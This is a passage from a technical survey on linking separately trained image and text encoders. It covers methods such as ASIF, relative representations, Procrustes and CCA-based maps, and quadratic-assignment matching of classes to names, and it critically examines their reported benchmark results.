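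ASIF's 53.0% with DINO is the more relevant figure, and it is well above the 31.3% that CLIP reached with 15 million pairs. But CLIP had to learn everything from those pairs, whereas ASIF starts from two encoders already trained on large amounts of separate data. ASIF therefore reduces the number of pairs needed, but not the total amount of data. With only 10,000 pairs, its accuracy on ImageNet was 18%.

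ASIF's result on Pets helps to explain why the linear map of Gröger, Wen and colleagues did so badly on breeds of cat and dog. ASIF with DINO reached 74.7% on Pets, compared with 13.2% for their map. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the encoders and methods differ and ASIF had twenty times as many pairs. But ASIF's result does show that an image encoder trained without labels can separate breeds well enough for a text encoder to name most of them, provided that the captions contain the names.

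ASIF involves no training, but Norelli and colleagues used labelled ImageNet images to choose k and p, then kept those values for the other benchmarks. They call the method relatively insensitive to the two settings, but in their results one model scored 71.5% on Pets with the values chosen on ImageNet and 63% with values chosen on CIFAR-100.

### Tracing a label to stored pairs

After truncation, only stored pairs that are among the k nearest to both the image and the text affect the score. One can inspect those pairs and see how much each contributed. CLIP doesn't allow this, because its training spreads the influence of every pair over all the weights.

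Norelli and colleagues give the example of a photo of a triumphal arch, with k reduced to 23 to shorten the list. The nearest stored images were mostly other triumphal arches, with captions such as "The Arch of Titus, Rome", followed by more general pictures of ruins and monuments. One of the closest images had a caption about AC Milan's players celebrating on a bus. This faulty pair didn't affect the result, because its caption was not near the text "a photo of a triumphal arch", but the list made it easy to find. Deleting the pair's two embeddings removes it from the model completely.

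Adding pairs is just as quick. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten classes, ASIF with DINO scored 29.4% and CLIP 54.1%. Many of the stored pairs behind ASIF's decisions did not contain satellite images. One paired a map of a drainage network with a caption about "a satellite image of a canal, a river, a waterway, or a stream". Norelli and colleagues then added 100 EuroSAT images with captions of the form "a satellite image of [class name]", and accuracy rose to about 82%. These captions contain the correct class names, so the new score is no longer zero-shot. It measures how well ASIF uses 100 labelled examples, which CLIP did not get.

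This kind of tracing shows which captions supplied the word "arch", but not why the image encoder placed the photos close together. They may be close together because of the arch, the stone or the blue sky behind it, and the list of pairs would look much the same in each case.

The meaning of the labels also depends on the collection. As Norelli and colleagues point out, if the 23 captions had been file names or camera settings, no encoder could have produced the right class. Two people using the same encoders with different collections can get different labels for the same image. An ASIF label therefore describes the encoder's neighbourhoods as the people who wrote the captions would. A label may be wrong because a caption is poor, or missing because the collection doesn't cover the subject.

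### Memory and speed

The stored embeddings are part of the model. With 768 numbers for each image and each text, 1.6 million pairs come to about 2.5 billion numbers, or roughly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The model must also compare each new image with all the stored images. Norelli and colleagues report that their unoptimised version took less than twice as long as CLIP. They suggest compressing the embeddings and using a search index to avoid the full comparison, but they didn't test how either would affect accuracy. They also noticed that decisions used a fairly small part of the collection, so one could probably delete many unused pairs.

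### Choosing the anchors

ASIF stores every available pair, but a shorter list of anchors saves memory and may be the only option when pairs are scarce. The simplest way to choose a short list is at random. Moschella and colleagues compared random selection with three alternatives: farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the item farthest from the anchors already chosen; choosing the items nearest to cluster centres; and, for words, choosing the most frequent ones.

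On the word embeddings, farthest-point sampling and clustering did about as well as random choice. Choosing anchors from the 1,000 or so most frequent words did worse, with an MRR of 0.84 from FastText to Word2Vec instead of 0.94. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, farthest-point sampling raised the MRR from 0.27–0.30 to 0.37–0.39, and cluster centres lowered it slightly. Moschella and colleagues suggest that clustering favours crowded regions, while farthest-point sampling covers the space more evenly. They still recommend random choice as the default because it takes no computation.

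Anchors don't have to come from the same source as the items they describe. In another experiment, the team trained a classifier to tell positive English product reviews from negative ones, then applied it to Spanish reviews processed by a separate Spanish encoder. Without anchors, the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 44 out of 100. It rose to 83 with translated reviews as anchors and 79 with pairs of sentences from Wikipedia. Sentiment is a coarse distinction, though, and the EuroSAT result shows that unsuitable anchors can do much more harm when the subject is far from anything in the collection.

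Other work tries to make each anchor more useful. *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024) groups the items into clusters, one per anchor, and uses the centre of each cluster as the anchor instead of a single item. *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations* (2023) starts from only a few known pairs. It initialises the missing anchors in the second space with random embeddings and then optimises them, which reduces the number of known pairs needed by a factor of about ten.

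### Learned anchors and whitening

*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) changes both the anchors and the measure of similarity. Each anchor is a weighted average of many paired items, with positive weights that add up to 1 and are the same in every space. If an anchor is 60% one item and 40% another in the first space, it is the same mix in the second, so the two versions still correspond. Averaging also cancels some of the accidental differences between encoders. Training chooses the weights so that the anchors cover the space and point in different directions. In a second version, training also pulls together the relative representations of the same item in different encoders.

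Instead of the cosine, Svendsen and colleagues use a whitened inner product:

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the mean embedding and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how these variations go together. Subtracting μ deals with translation. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ evens out directions in which the space is stretched, as is common in transformers.

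With one number per embedding, the formula is (x − μ)(a − μ)/σ². If x = 3, a = 5, μ = 1 and σ² = 4, the result is 2. Multiplying every embedding by 10 and adding 7 changes these values to 37, 57, 17 and 400, but the result is still 2. With longer embeddings, any invertible linear map followed by a shift also leaves the result unchanged, whereas cosine similarity is unchanged only by rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling. In practice, Svendsen and colleagues add a correction to keep Σ⁻¹ stable, so the result is only approximately unchanged.

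They first trained a classifier on the relative representations from one image encoder and tested it on those from another, using 300 anchors and CIFAR-100 images in 20 broad classes. They did the same with reviews in five languages. In a third test, they used a sentence's representation in one small language model to search for the same sentence in another. The ranges below cover all combinations of different encoders, and the right-hand column is for the version trained across encoders.

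| Test | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Four image encoders, F1 | 53–82 | 78–92 |
| Text encoders for five languages, F1 | 67–81 | 86–92 |
| Four language models, retrieval at rank 1 | 0.3–9.9% | 82–96% |

The gains are large, and most classification scores are within a few points of those from a classifier trained on the encoder's own embeddings. But the sentences in the retrieval test came from templates, so one shouldn't expect similar figures for ordinary text.

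The improvement depends on using both whitening and learned anchors. With the cosine, learned anchors were hardly better than random ones. Whitening with random anchors improved retrieval, but classification was often less accurate than with the original method. Svendsen and colleagues suspect that a random anchor can lie close to the mean, where a whitened product is small and sensitive to noise.

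Building the 300 anchors takes more than 300 pairs. Each anchor is an average over a larger set of paired items, and performance kept improving noticeably until that set contained 5,000 to 10,000 of them. The mean and covariance can come from unpaired data. Averaging also makes the anchors harder to inspect than ASIF's, because each one no longer stands for a single captioned photograph.

None of these experiments connects an image encoder with a text encoder. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, come closer with another replacement for the cosine. They draw a straight line from an item's embedding to the anchor's, pass points on this line through a small trained network, and add up the distances between successive outputs. With 1,000 anchors, this raised the average MRR between image encoders on ImageNet from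 0.22 to 0.57. It also improved the matching of images with captions on Flickr30k, but that test used CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from image-text pairs.

Whitening could still help with separately trained image and text encoders. Stretching a space changes which items are neighbours, so part of the disagreement that Koepke and colleagues measured may come from differences in stretching that a whitened product would remove. Running ASIF on the same encoders and pairs with and without whitening would test this with little compute.

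## How can one space be translated into the other by a fitted map?

A fitted map takes an image embedding x and returns a vector T(x) in the text encoder's coordinates, ideally close to where that encoder would put a matching text. The text embeddings don't change, so a classifier or search index built on them still works. It would not work with relative representations, which replace both embeddings with lists of similarities. Once T has been calculated, the image-text pairs can be discarded, whereas ASIF has to store all of them.

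### Affine, linear and orthogonal maps

Let the pairs be (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is the embedding of an image and yᵢ the embedding of its text. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, compared four maps, which differ in how much freedom they allow:

- An affine map is T(x) = Rx + b, where R is any matrix and b is a fixed shift. The team fitted it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts R and b to reduce the error.
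- A linear map leaves out b. Least squares chooses the R that minimises Σ ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖². If there are enough pairs, the solution is R = (Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ)(Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹.
- An orthogonal map is a linear map that keeps all lengths and angles. The Procrustes fit finds the best one directly.
- An orthogonalised linear map starts as the least-squares solution, which one then replaces with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

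A linear map between two 768-dimensional spaces has 589,824 free parameters. With fewer than 768 pairs, infinitely many linear maps fit every pair exactly, and most of those maps are useless for new images. An orthogonal map has about half as many free parameters and can't stretch the space to fit chance patterns in the data.

### The Procrustes fit

A matrix R is orthogonal if RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. We want the orthogonal R that minimises

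Σ ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖² = Σ ( ‖Rxᵢ‖² + ‖yᵢ‖² − 2 yᵢ·(Rxᵢ) ).

R keeps lengths, so ‖Rxᵢ‖ equals ‖xᵢ‖ and the first two terms are the same for every R. The best R therefore maximises Σ yᵢ·(Rxᵢ). This sum equals tr(CᵀR), where C = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection: C = USVᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal, with entries s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Then

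tr(CᵀR) = tr(VSUᵀR) = tr(SUᵀRV) = Σ sₖZₖₖ, with Z = UᵀRV.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry of Z is 1, which means Z = I and

R = UVᵀ.

C is a sum over pairs, and untruncated ASIF uses the same sum, apart from a transpose, as its matrix. The Procrustes fit keeps the two rotations in C and removes the stretch, which would otherwise give extra weight to the content that appears most often in the pairs.

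Take the pairs (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (−1, 0). Adding up the products yᵢxᵢᵀ gives

C = [0 −1; 1 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix is already orthogonal, so R = C. It is a quarter turn anticlockwise, and it sends a new embedding (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6).

Real pairs never agree this well. Suppose the second text is at (−0.8, 0.6) instead. The first pair still requires a turn of 90 degrees, but the second requires 53. The Procrustes fit turns both images by about 72 degrees and misses both texts slightly. The linear map fitted by least squares matches both texts exactly by shrinking the 90-degree angle between the images to the 53-degree angle between their texts. This is an improvement if images and texts do differ in this way, but if the second caption was just a poor one, the linear map reproduces its error.

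One decomposition takes little enough compute to repeat many times. When there are no pairs, Wasserstein Procrustes repeats it to refit the map after each new guess at which images and texts match.

### Unequal lengths and shifted spaces

An orthogonal matrix is square, but encoders often produce embeddings with different numbers of dimensions. Maiorca and colleagues add zeros to the embeddings with fewer dimensions, which doesn't change their norms or the angles between them. Yin and colleagues apply the decomposition directly to the rectangular matrix C, which makes UVᵀ rectangular too. The two approaches give the same map, apart from the extra coordinates. The map preserves all distances when it goes from the smaller space to the larger one. In the other direction it must drop some dimensions, and it keeps those that the pairs connect most strongly.

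A cruder solution is to cut the longer embeddings to the length of the shorter ones, as *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (2026) does for its Procrustes baseline. The order of the entries in an embedding usually has no meaning, so this discards information more or less at random and may understate how well Procrustes alignment works.

A rotation also can't undo a constant offset between two models, which can result from limited samples and mismatched datasets. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) therefore subtracts each model's mean embedding before the fit. Maiorca and colleagues go further and rescale each embedding dimension to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, using only the anchors to calculate the original mean and variance.

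### Which kind of map works best?

Maiorca and colleagues compared the maps by a test called stitching. They trained a classifier on one encoder's embeddings, translated a second encoder's embeddings into the first one's space, and measured the classifier's accuracy on them without further training. They used about as many random anchors as the embeddings have dimensions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over combinations of encoders. The first three datasets contain images and the last three contain text, and each test connects either two image encoders or two text encoders.

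| Dataset | Classifier with its own encoder | No map | Relative representations | Affine | Linear | Orthogonalised linear | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95 | 16 | 80 | 92 | 88 | 90 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76 | 7 | 30 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 71 |
| MNIST (digits) | 96 | 15 | 50 | 94 | 89 | 81 | 91 |
| TREC (questions) | 87 | 20 | 36 | 82 | 74 | 57 | 79 |
| AG News | 73 | 25 | 39 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 66 |
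| DBpedia | 78 | 7 | 16 | 66 | 62 | 57 | 66 |

The Procrustes and affine maps perform best throughout, and Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the encoders differ mostly by an orthogonal transformation. This is a reasonable reading of those two maps' results, since the affine map could also stretch the space but gained little over the Procrustes map. Their second argument is weaker. They say that orthogonalising the linear map improves its accuracy or lowers it only slightly, which would mean the map was already nearly orthogonal. But accuracy falls from 74% to 57% on TREC and from 89% to 81% on MNIST.

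The linear map probably did poorly because there were so few anchors. With about as many pairs as dimensions, least squares can fit the anchors almost perfectly, including their noise. With tens of thousands of pairs, the linear map might well outperform Procrustes, so the ranking in the table is most relevant when pairs are scarce. Rescaling each entry also stretches the space, which makes the full procedure slightly more flexible than a pure rotation. When the team instead scaled every embedding to length 1, Procrustes did slightly worse on most datasets and fell from 66% to 60% on DBpedia.

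Classification also tolerates some translation error, because a translated embedding only has to fall on the right side of a boundary. A stricter test used autoencoders, which rebuild an image from its embedding. For two autoencoders trained on MNIST with different random starts, the cosine similarity between translated and true embeddings was 0.94 with the affine map and 0.90 with Procrustes. Maiorca and colleagues take this and related work as evidence that a rotation doesn't fully describe how such spaces differ, although both maps produced about equally good digits.

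### Stitching images to texts

For images and texts, the team used N24News, a dataset of news articles with photographs, where the task is to assign each article to a category. They trained a separate classifier on the embeddings from each image and text encoder. They then fitted Procrustes maps with 2,000 article-photo pairs and gave each classifier embeddings translated from the other modality.

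The maps worked in both directions, but they worked better from text to images. An image classifier could even be more accurate on translated text embeddings than on the photographs it was trained on. Maiorca and colleagues attribute the difference to the broader data that language models learn from. A simpler explanation is that an article usually makes its category obvious, while a photo of a man at a lectern could belong to politics, business or sport. The extra information in the text can therefore improve accuracy more than the translation reduces it.

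This is good evidence that a rotation fitted on 2,000 pairs can connect the broad categories of an image space with those of a text space. It does not show that the map could find the article paired with a given photo among thousands. The results of Koepke, Zverev and colleagues on close neighbours suggest that this would be much harder. Even with true pairs, the orthogonal maps that Yin and colleagues fitted were still poor at identifying types of aircraft and traffic signs.

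### Keeping only what the two spaces share

An orthogonal map carries every direction of the image space into the text space without rescaling it. Some directions in either space have no counterpart in the other, such as a text encoder's directions for punctuation, and these add noise to every comparison.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) uses the image-text pairs to find directions the two spaces have in common. It first finds a direction a in the image space and a direction b in the text space for which a·xᵢ and b·yᵢ correlate as strongly as possible over the image-text pairs. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair of directions to give values uncorrelated with those from earlier directions. The correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … measure how much each pair of directions shares.

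One decomposition gives all of them. Centre the embeddings, and let Σₓ and Σᵧ be their covariance matrices and Σₓᵧ the covariance between images and texts. Then decompose

Σₓ^(−1/2) Σₓᵧ Σᵧ^(−1/2) = UPVᵀ.

The diagonal of P holds the correlations, and the maps into the common space are A = UᵀΣₓ^(−1/2) for images and B = VᵀΣᵧ^(−1/2) for texts. CCA is close to a Procrustes fit on whitened embeddings, but it also keeps the correlations, which Procrustes discards along with the stretch. Later work has tried to extend CCA to unpaired data.

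Li, Chinchali and Topcu (2024), in *CSA*, turn this into a score for images and texts. CSA stands for canonical similarity analysis. It keeps the s best-correlated directions and weights each by its correlation:

S(x, y) = Σ ρₖ (Ax)ₖ (By)ₖ / ( ‖(Ax)₁…ₛ‖ · ‖(By)₁…ₛ‖ ),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to s and the lengths in the denominator include only those s entries.

Suppose the common space has two directions, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1. A photo is at (1, 2), its correct caption at (1, −2) and a wrong caption at (−1, 2). The plain cosine is −0.6 for the correct caption and 0.6 for the wrong one, because the second direction has large values but is mostly noise. Weighting each direction's contribution by its correlation changes the scores to 0.1 and −0.1, so the correct caption scores higher.

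The best number of directions, s, depends on the task. When Li and colleagues searched for captions for Flickr30k images, the first result was right for 18.1% of images at s = 10, 59.3% at s = 200 and 50.2% at s = 750. When they looked for wrongly labelled ImageNet images, results kept improving up to s = 700, the largest value they tried. Someone with few pairs would have to set some of them aside to choose s.

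### Does CSA beat CLIP with 50,000 times fewer pairs?

CSA connects DINOv2 with GTR, a sentence encoder. The paper's abstract claims that the method outperforms CLIP on ImageNet classification with 50,000 times fewer image-text pairs. CSA used 35,000 pairs, while the large open version of CLIP it was compared with used 2 billion, about 57,000 times as many. As with ASIF, the count excludes the data used to train the two encoders separately, which the paper acknowledges.

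The bigger problem is that CSA was trained on labelled examples of every class in the test, while CLIP did the task zero-shot. CSA's 35,000 pairs were ImageNet training images, each paired with the sentence "This is an image of" followed by its class name. With 1,000 classes, that is an average of about 35 images per sentence. The test used new ImageNet images, which CSA had to match to the same 1,000 sentences.

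This makes CSA close to an ordinary classifier in this experiment. Applying CCA to embeddings and class labels is a classical method called linear discriminant analysis, and the text here was only the labels in another form. This also explains why CSA still classified 70% of images correctly after Li and colleagues had shuffled half of the training labels, a result that would be very surprising with captions. The correct labels for a class all point the same way, while the wrong ones point in many directions and largely cancel out. The linear map that Gröger, Wen and colleagues fitted to captions reached only 24.7%. The encoders and methods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from using labels instead of captions.

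In a fairer comparison in the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings from both methods, so CLIP had the same labelled images as CSA. CSA was ahead with 5,000 images, but CLIP was 5% better with 35,000. The advantage on ImageNet therefore depends largely on which method receives the labels. DINOv2's ImageNet-like training images may also have helped CSA.

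Flickr30k is a better test of alignment because its test captions are new sentences rather than a fixed list of labels. The table shows the percentage of first results that were correct.

| Method | Caption for an image | Image for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| CSA | 59.3 | 44.7 |
| ASIF, same encoders and pairs | 25.6 | 0.1 |
| CLIP | 92.9 | 79.5 |

CSA scores much higher than ASIF with the same pairs, but ASIF was designed for a far larger collection. CSA also scores well above the roughly 20% that Yin and colleagues reached without pairs, though they used other encoders and a smaller version of the benchmark. It is still far behind CLIP. The CSA paper is unclear about how many pairs were used for fitting. One table lists 5,000 images and 25,000 captions for CSA, while the appendix gives those numbers for the test set and describes a fitting set of 145,000 images with five captions each,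 which is more images than Flickr30k contains.

CSA slightly outperformed CLIP in one test with real captions, which involved detecting news captions that misrepresent a photo. CSA, fitted on 41,006 captioned news photos, scored 0.70 and CLIP scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is some evidence that CSA uses pairs efficiently when they come from the same source as the test data, but the headline ImageNet result provides little evidence about aligning two encoders for general use.

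### Going through CLIP's image space

Without any new captions, one can also fit a map from the embedding space of another image encoder, such as DINO, to the space that CLIP's image and text encoders share. Passing any image through both image encoders gives a training pair for the map. The mapped embeddings can then be compared with CLIP's text embeddings.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, do this in three steps.

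1. Pass ImageNet images through an image encoder f and through CLIP's image encoder g.
2. Fit an affine map by minimising the average of ‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖² over the images.
3. Embed a text with CLIP's text encoder and compare it by cosine with Wᵀf(x) + b for any new image x.

The map is affine because a more flexible function could change the meaning of the embeddings. Fitting a map between two image encoders is easier than fitting one between an image encoder and a text encoder, since image encoders' representations are far more similar to each other than to those of text encoders. In a test with another image encoder as the target, fitting the map on a fifth of ImageNet's training images gave about the same result as using all of them, and so did using only the images from about a third of the classes.

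The encoders were much smaller than CLIP's and were trained only on ImageNet. On a task with 17 broad classes grouped from ImageNet classes, self-supervised vision transformers reached 85%, with no labels used in their training or in the fit. On handwritten and photographed digits, most encoders barely did better than chance. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet doesn't require an encoder to distinguish a 3 from an 8, and a map can't recover a distinction that is missing from the encoder's output.

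They also report that most encoders recognised colours better than CLIP did. That test had only 11 images, one plain patch per colour, so each patch changes the score by about nine points. On photographs with labelled attributes, colours were the least reliable attributes and object parts the most reliable.

They also tried fitting the map directly to ImageNet's labels, using CLIP's embeddings of the class names as targets, instead of predicting CLIP's image embeddings. For four encoders, this raised zero-shot accuracy by 5 points on average on datasets related to ImageNet and lowered it by 11 points on unrelated ones such as textures, shapes and house numbers. A map fitted to a list of labels becomes good at those labels partly by discarding information that other tasks need. CSA's map for ImageNet might have the same weakness, but Li and colleagues didn't test this because they fitted a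 new map for each dataset.

### GPUA

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Unsupervised Alignment for Heterogeneous Foundation Models*, use the same approach with an orthogonal map. Their method, GPUA, translates the embeddings of a vision-only encoder into the space of a model like CLIP, as earlier work did with the word embeddings of two languages. It is partly meant to improve on CLIP, whose image embeddings tend to be coarse, by bringing in the other encoder's finer visual distinctions. An orthogonal map suits this purpose because it preserves the distances between the image embeddings.

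According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, GPUA first uses optimal transport to find soft correspondences, in which one item can match several others to different degrees. Optimal transport matches two whole collections with the smallest total mismatch. A Procrustes fit to these correspondences then gives the map. Yu and colleagues report strong gains in zero-shot recognition and in segmentation (outlining the objects in an image), with almost no extra computation.

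They call the method unsupervised because it uses no labels and leaves both models unchanged. That is accurate for the fitting step, but the target space comes from a model trained on image-text pairs, and Yin and colleagues class both GPUA and Text-to-Concept as methods that depend on paired supervision. Success with this approach shows that two image encoders have similar spaces, but it is not evidence that separately trained image and text encoders do, because the text encoder it uses was trained together with images.

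### Whose description is it?

Someone who only wants to name what an image encoder has learned may not mind that CLIP was trained on image-text pairs. But the names then depend on CLIP. The map keeps what helps to predict CLIP's embeddings, so it can lose a distinction that the first encoder makes and CLIP doesn't. Weaknesses in CLIP's text encoder can also affect the names. Moayeri and colleagues found that it often ignores negation, so they searched for "a cat that is orange and not indoors" by scoring "cat", "orange" and "indoors" separately and requiring a low score for "indoors".

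They also tested the opposite direction, from a vector to a word. They took the vector that an ImageNet classifier uses for each class, mapped it into CLIP's space and had a language model produce one word for it. People who saw a collage of images from the class judged the word relevant in 92–95% of cases, depending on the classifier. This is encouraging, but relevance is a weak test, since "dog" would count as relevant to a collage of beagles.

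Their example of a truck that a classifier mistook for a ship shows how such names can still be useful. They had built the classifier on the similarities between images and 28 named attributes, so they could see how much each attribute contributed. "Blue" counted far more towards "ship" than towards "truck", and the photo contained a lot of blue sky. This explanation is reliable in that the classifier did calculate its answer using the score for "blue". It would take a separate test, such as changing the colour of the sky and running the image encoder again, to find out whether the encoder had responded to the colour or to something else that CLIP associates with the word.

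## Can image classes be matched to their names with no pairs at all?

Classes are easier to match than single photographs. A dataset with ten classes has only ten items to match with ten names, and averaging over many photos removes much of what is peculiar to each photo. The vector xᵢ is the average of the image encoder's embeddings of all photos in class i. Each vector yⱼ is the average of the text encoder's embeddings of a few short descriptions of one class. The text vectors are in an unknown order, so the task is to find which y belongs to which x.

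If cats are more like dogs than like planes in both spaces, this relation narrows down which vector could belong to which name.

### Matching two tables of similarities

Let X(i, k) be the similarity between image classes i and k, and Y(j, l) the similarity between texts j and l. A one-to-one matching is a permutation π, which gives image class i the text π(i). Its cost is

D(π) = Σ ( X(i, k) − Y(π(i), π(k)) )²,

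where the sum runs over all pairs of classes. The method returns the permutation with the lowest cost.

Suppose the image similarities are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and plane, and 0.3 for dog and plane. The text similarities, in the same order, are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.25. The true matching costs (0.8 − 0.7)² + (0.2 − 0.1)² + (0.3 − 0.25)² = 0.0225. Three classes allow six matchings:

| Words given to the cat, dog and plane photos | Cost |
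|---|---|
| cat, dog, plane | 0.0225 |
| dog, cat, plane | 0.0525 |
| plane, dog, cat | 0.4725 |
| dog, plane, cat | 0.5925 |
| plane, cat, dog | 0.6525 |
| cat, plane, dog | 0.7425 |

The true matching has the lowest score, but swapping cat and dog raises the score by only 0.03, while swapping cat and plane raises it by 0.45. Similar classes are the easiest to confuse because they have nearly the same similarities to everything else. Here, cat and dog differ only in that dog is slightly closer to plane in both spaces. If the similarity between the words "dog" and "plane" were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the true matching would score 0.0825 and the swap 0.0725, so the method would return the swap.

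One can also write the matching as a table P, with P(i, j) = 1 if image class i gets text j and 0 otherwise. Every row and every column contains a single 1. The problem is then to minimise

Σ ( X(i, k) − Y(j, l) )² P(i, j) P(k, l)

over i, j, k and l. This is a quadratic assignment problem (QAP), so called because each term multiplies two decisions. The cost of giving "cat" to one group of photos depends on which group gets "dog". If each match had a cost of its own, the problem would be a linear assignment, which a computer solves exactly and quickly. No known method does this for every QAP, and trying all the permutations soon becomes impossible. There are 3.6 million for ten classes and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

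Multiplying out the square gives two sums that are the same for every permutation, minus twice the sum of X(i, k) Y(π(i), π(k)). The matching with the smallest total squared difference is therefore the one that maximizes this last sum. If the tables are centred, it also has the highest CKA.

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance uses distances inside each space instead of similarities. In its general form, it minimises

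Σ ( dₓ(i, k) − dᵧ(j, l) )² T(i, j) T(k, l),

where T(i, j) is the share of item i that goes to item j, so one item can be split among several. If every item must go to exactly one other, this is again a QAP. For embeddings of length 1, a similarity s corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2s). In the example, this changes the three lowest costs to 0.028, 0.047 and 0.524, in the same order as before.

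### Do more classes make it easier?

With two classes, each table contains a single similarity, and swapping the names leaves it unchanged. With more classes, each class has a more distinctive set of similarities to the others. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) makes this argument about how children might learn words. Roads and Love built one set of embeddings from text and another from objects people had labelled in photographs. They then generated many mappings of varying accuracy between the two sets and scored each by the rank correlation between the two similarity tables.

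With 10 concepts, accurate mappings scored hardly better than inaccurate ones. The correlation between accuracy and score was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, and 0.96 with 100. Roads and Love concluded that the problem gets easier as the number of concepts grows.

This is true of the information in the tables, but they generated mappings of known accuracy instead of searching for the best one, and the search gets much harder with more concepts. They also found "misleading mappings", which are wrong but score higher than the true one. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for swapping a fruit with a musical instrument. A high score is therefore good evidence that a mapping is mostly right, but weak evidence that it hasn't swapped two similar concepts.

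### Kernel matching with some known pairs

Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, looked for the permutation of a set of captions that gives the highest CKA with a set of images. This quadratic assignment problem (QAP) needs no pairs in principle, but they gave the solver 320 known image-caption pairs and used it to match 500 further images with their captions. The known pairs stay fixed while the solver reorders the other 500 captions. Each new image then has 320 similarities to images with known captions, much as in a relative representation, so the problem is far easier than one without pairs.

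Their second method, local CKA, always needs known pairs. To score an image against a caption, it adds them to the known pairs as if they matched, then calculates the CKA of the enlarged set. A wrong caption makes the two tables less alike, which lowers the score. To match a batch, the method calculates this score for every image-caption combination and solves a linear assignment problem.

For example, suppose the dog and plane photos are already matched to their names, and we want to name the cat photo. With the similarities above, adding the word "cat" gives a CKA of 0.996. A word such as "ship", with a similarity of 0.1 to "dog" and 0.6 to "plane", gives 0.59.

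The table shows the percentage of the 500 images that received the right caption. All rows except the last connect DINOv2 with All-Roberta-large-v1, a sentence encoder. NoCaps contains objects that COCO lacks, and the known pairs came from COCO in both tests.

| Method | COCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|
| QAP with 320 known pairs | 66.0 | 57.7 |
| Local CKA | 64.3 | 58.7 |
| Relative representations | 47.7 | 46.0 |
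| Linear map | 45.1 | 38.1 |
| CLIP's own two encoders | 97.1 | 99.5 |

The comparison is not quite fair to the linear map. Maniparambil and colleagues chose the other methods' known pairs to cover the image space evenly, which raised the QAP's accuracy by about eight points in a separate test. The linear map got random pairs, and it had fewer pairs than the embeddings have dimensions, a situation where a Procrustes fit usually does better. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the linear map was more accurate than local CKA with all three image encoders they tried. With DINOv2, the accuracies were 73.5% for the linear map and 67.7% for local CKA.

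### The shuffling test

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, used no known pairs for matching. They first checked whether the true matching scores better than other matchings. Starting with correctly paired COCO images and captions, they shuffled a growing share of the captions, and the neighbour overlap fell steadily. CKA and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance also got steadily worse on every dataset they tried. Maniparambil and colleagues had already found this for CKA, which fell from 0.72 to 0.46 when they shuffled 20% of 5,000 captions, and to 0.01 when they shuffled all of them.

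According to a footnote, the same thing happens with untrained, randomly initialised networks. The appendix shows one curve for untrained vision networks and another for raw pixel values. Both lie far below the curves of trained encoders but slope the same way. Schnaus and colleagues explain that pictures of related things often have similar colours, such as the green background behind many farm animals. An untrained network roughly preserves the distances between pixel values, so it keeps this information.

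A downward slope is therefore not evidence that an encoder has learned concepts, and it does not show that the true matching scores best. A random shuffle mostly exchanges unrelated captions, which lowers the score a lot. The matchings most likely to score as well as the true one, or better, are the few that exchange only similar items. The test gives a reason to try searching for the best-scoring matching, but only the matching experiments can show whether that matching is the true one.

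### Searching for the best permutation

Finding the minimum requires a good solver. Schnaus and colleagues adapted one from 1998 by Peter Hahn and Thomas Grant, which calculates a lower limit on the cost and keeps raising it:

1. Assume that image class i gets text j. Find the cheapest way to match the other classes, counting only the costs that involve this match. This is a linear assignment.
2. Do the same for every other combination of i and j, which gives a table of minimum costs.
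3. Solve one more linear assignment on this table. No permutation can cost less than the result.
4. Spread the costs that this limit does not yet include over the remaining terms and repeat.

Every linear assignment also produces a permutation. The adapted solver calculates the full objective value of each permutation and keeps the one with the lowest value. If the lower bound rises to that value, the permutation must be optimal.

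The original solver stores a cost for every combination of two image classes and two texts. That is N⁴ numbers for N classes, or 100 million for 100 classes. The part of the cost that depends on the matching is a product of one entry from each table, so the team's "factorised" version stores only the two tables and a set of corrections, which take on the order of N³ numbers. The running time still grows as N⁵, so twice as many classes take about 32 times as long.

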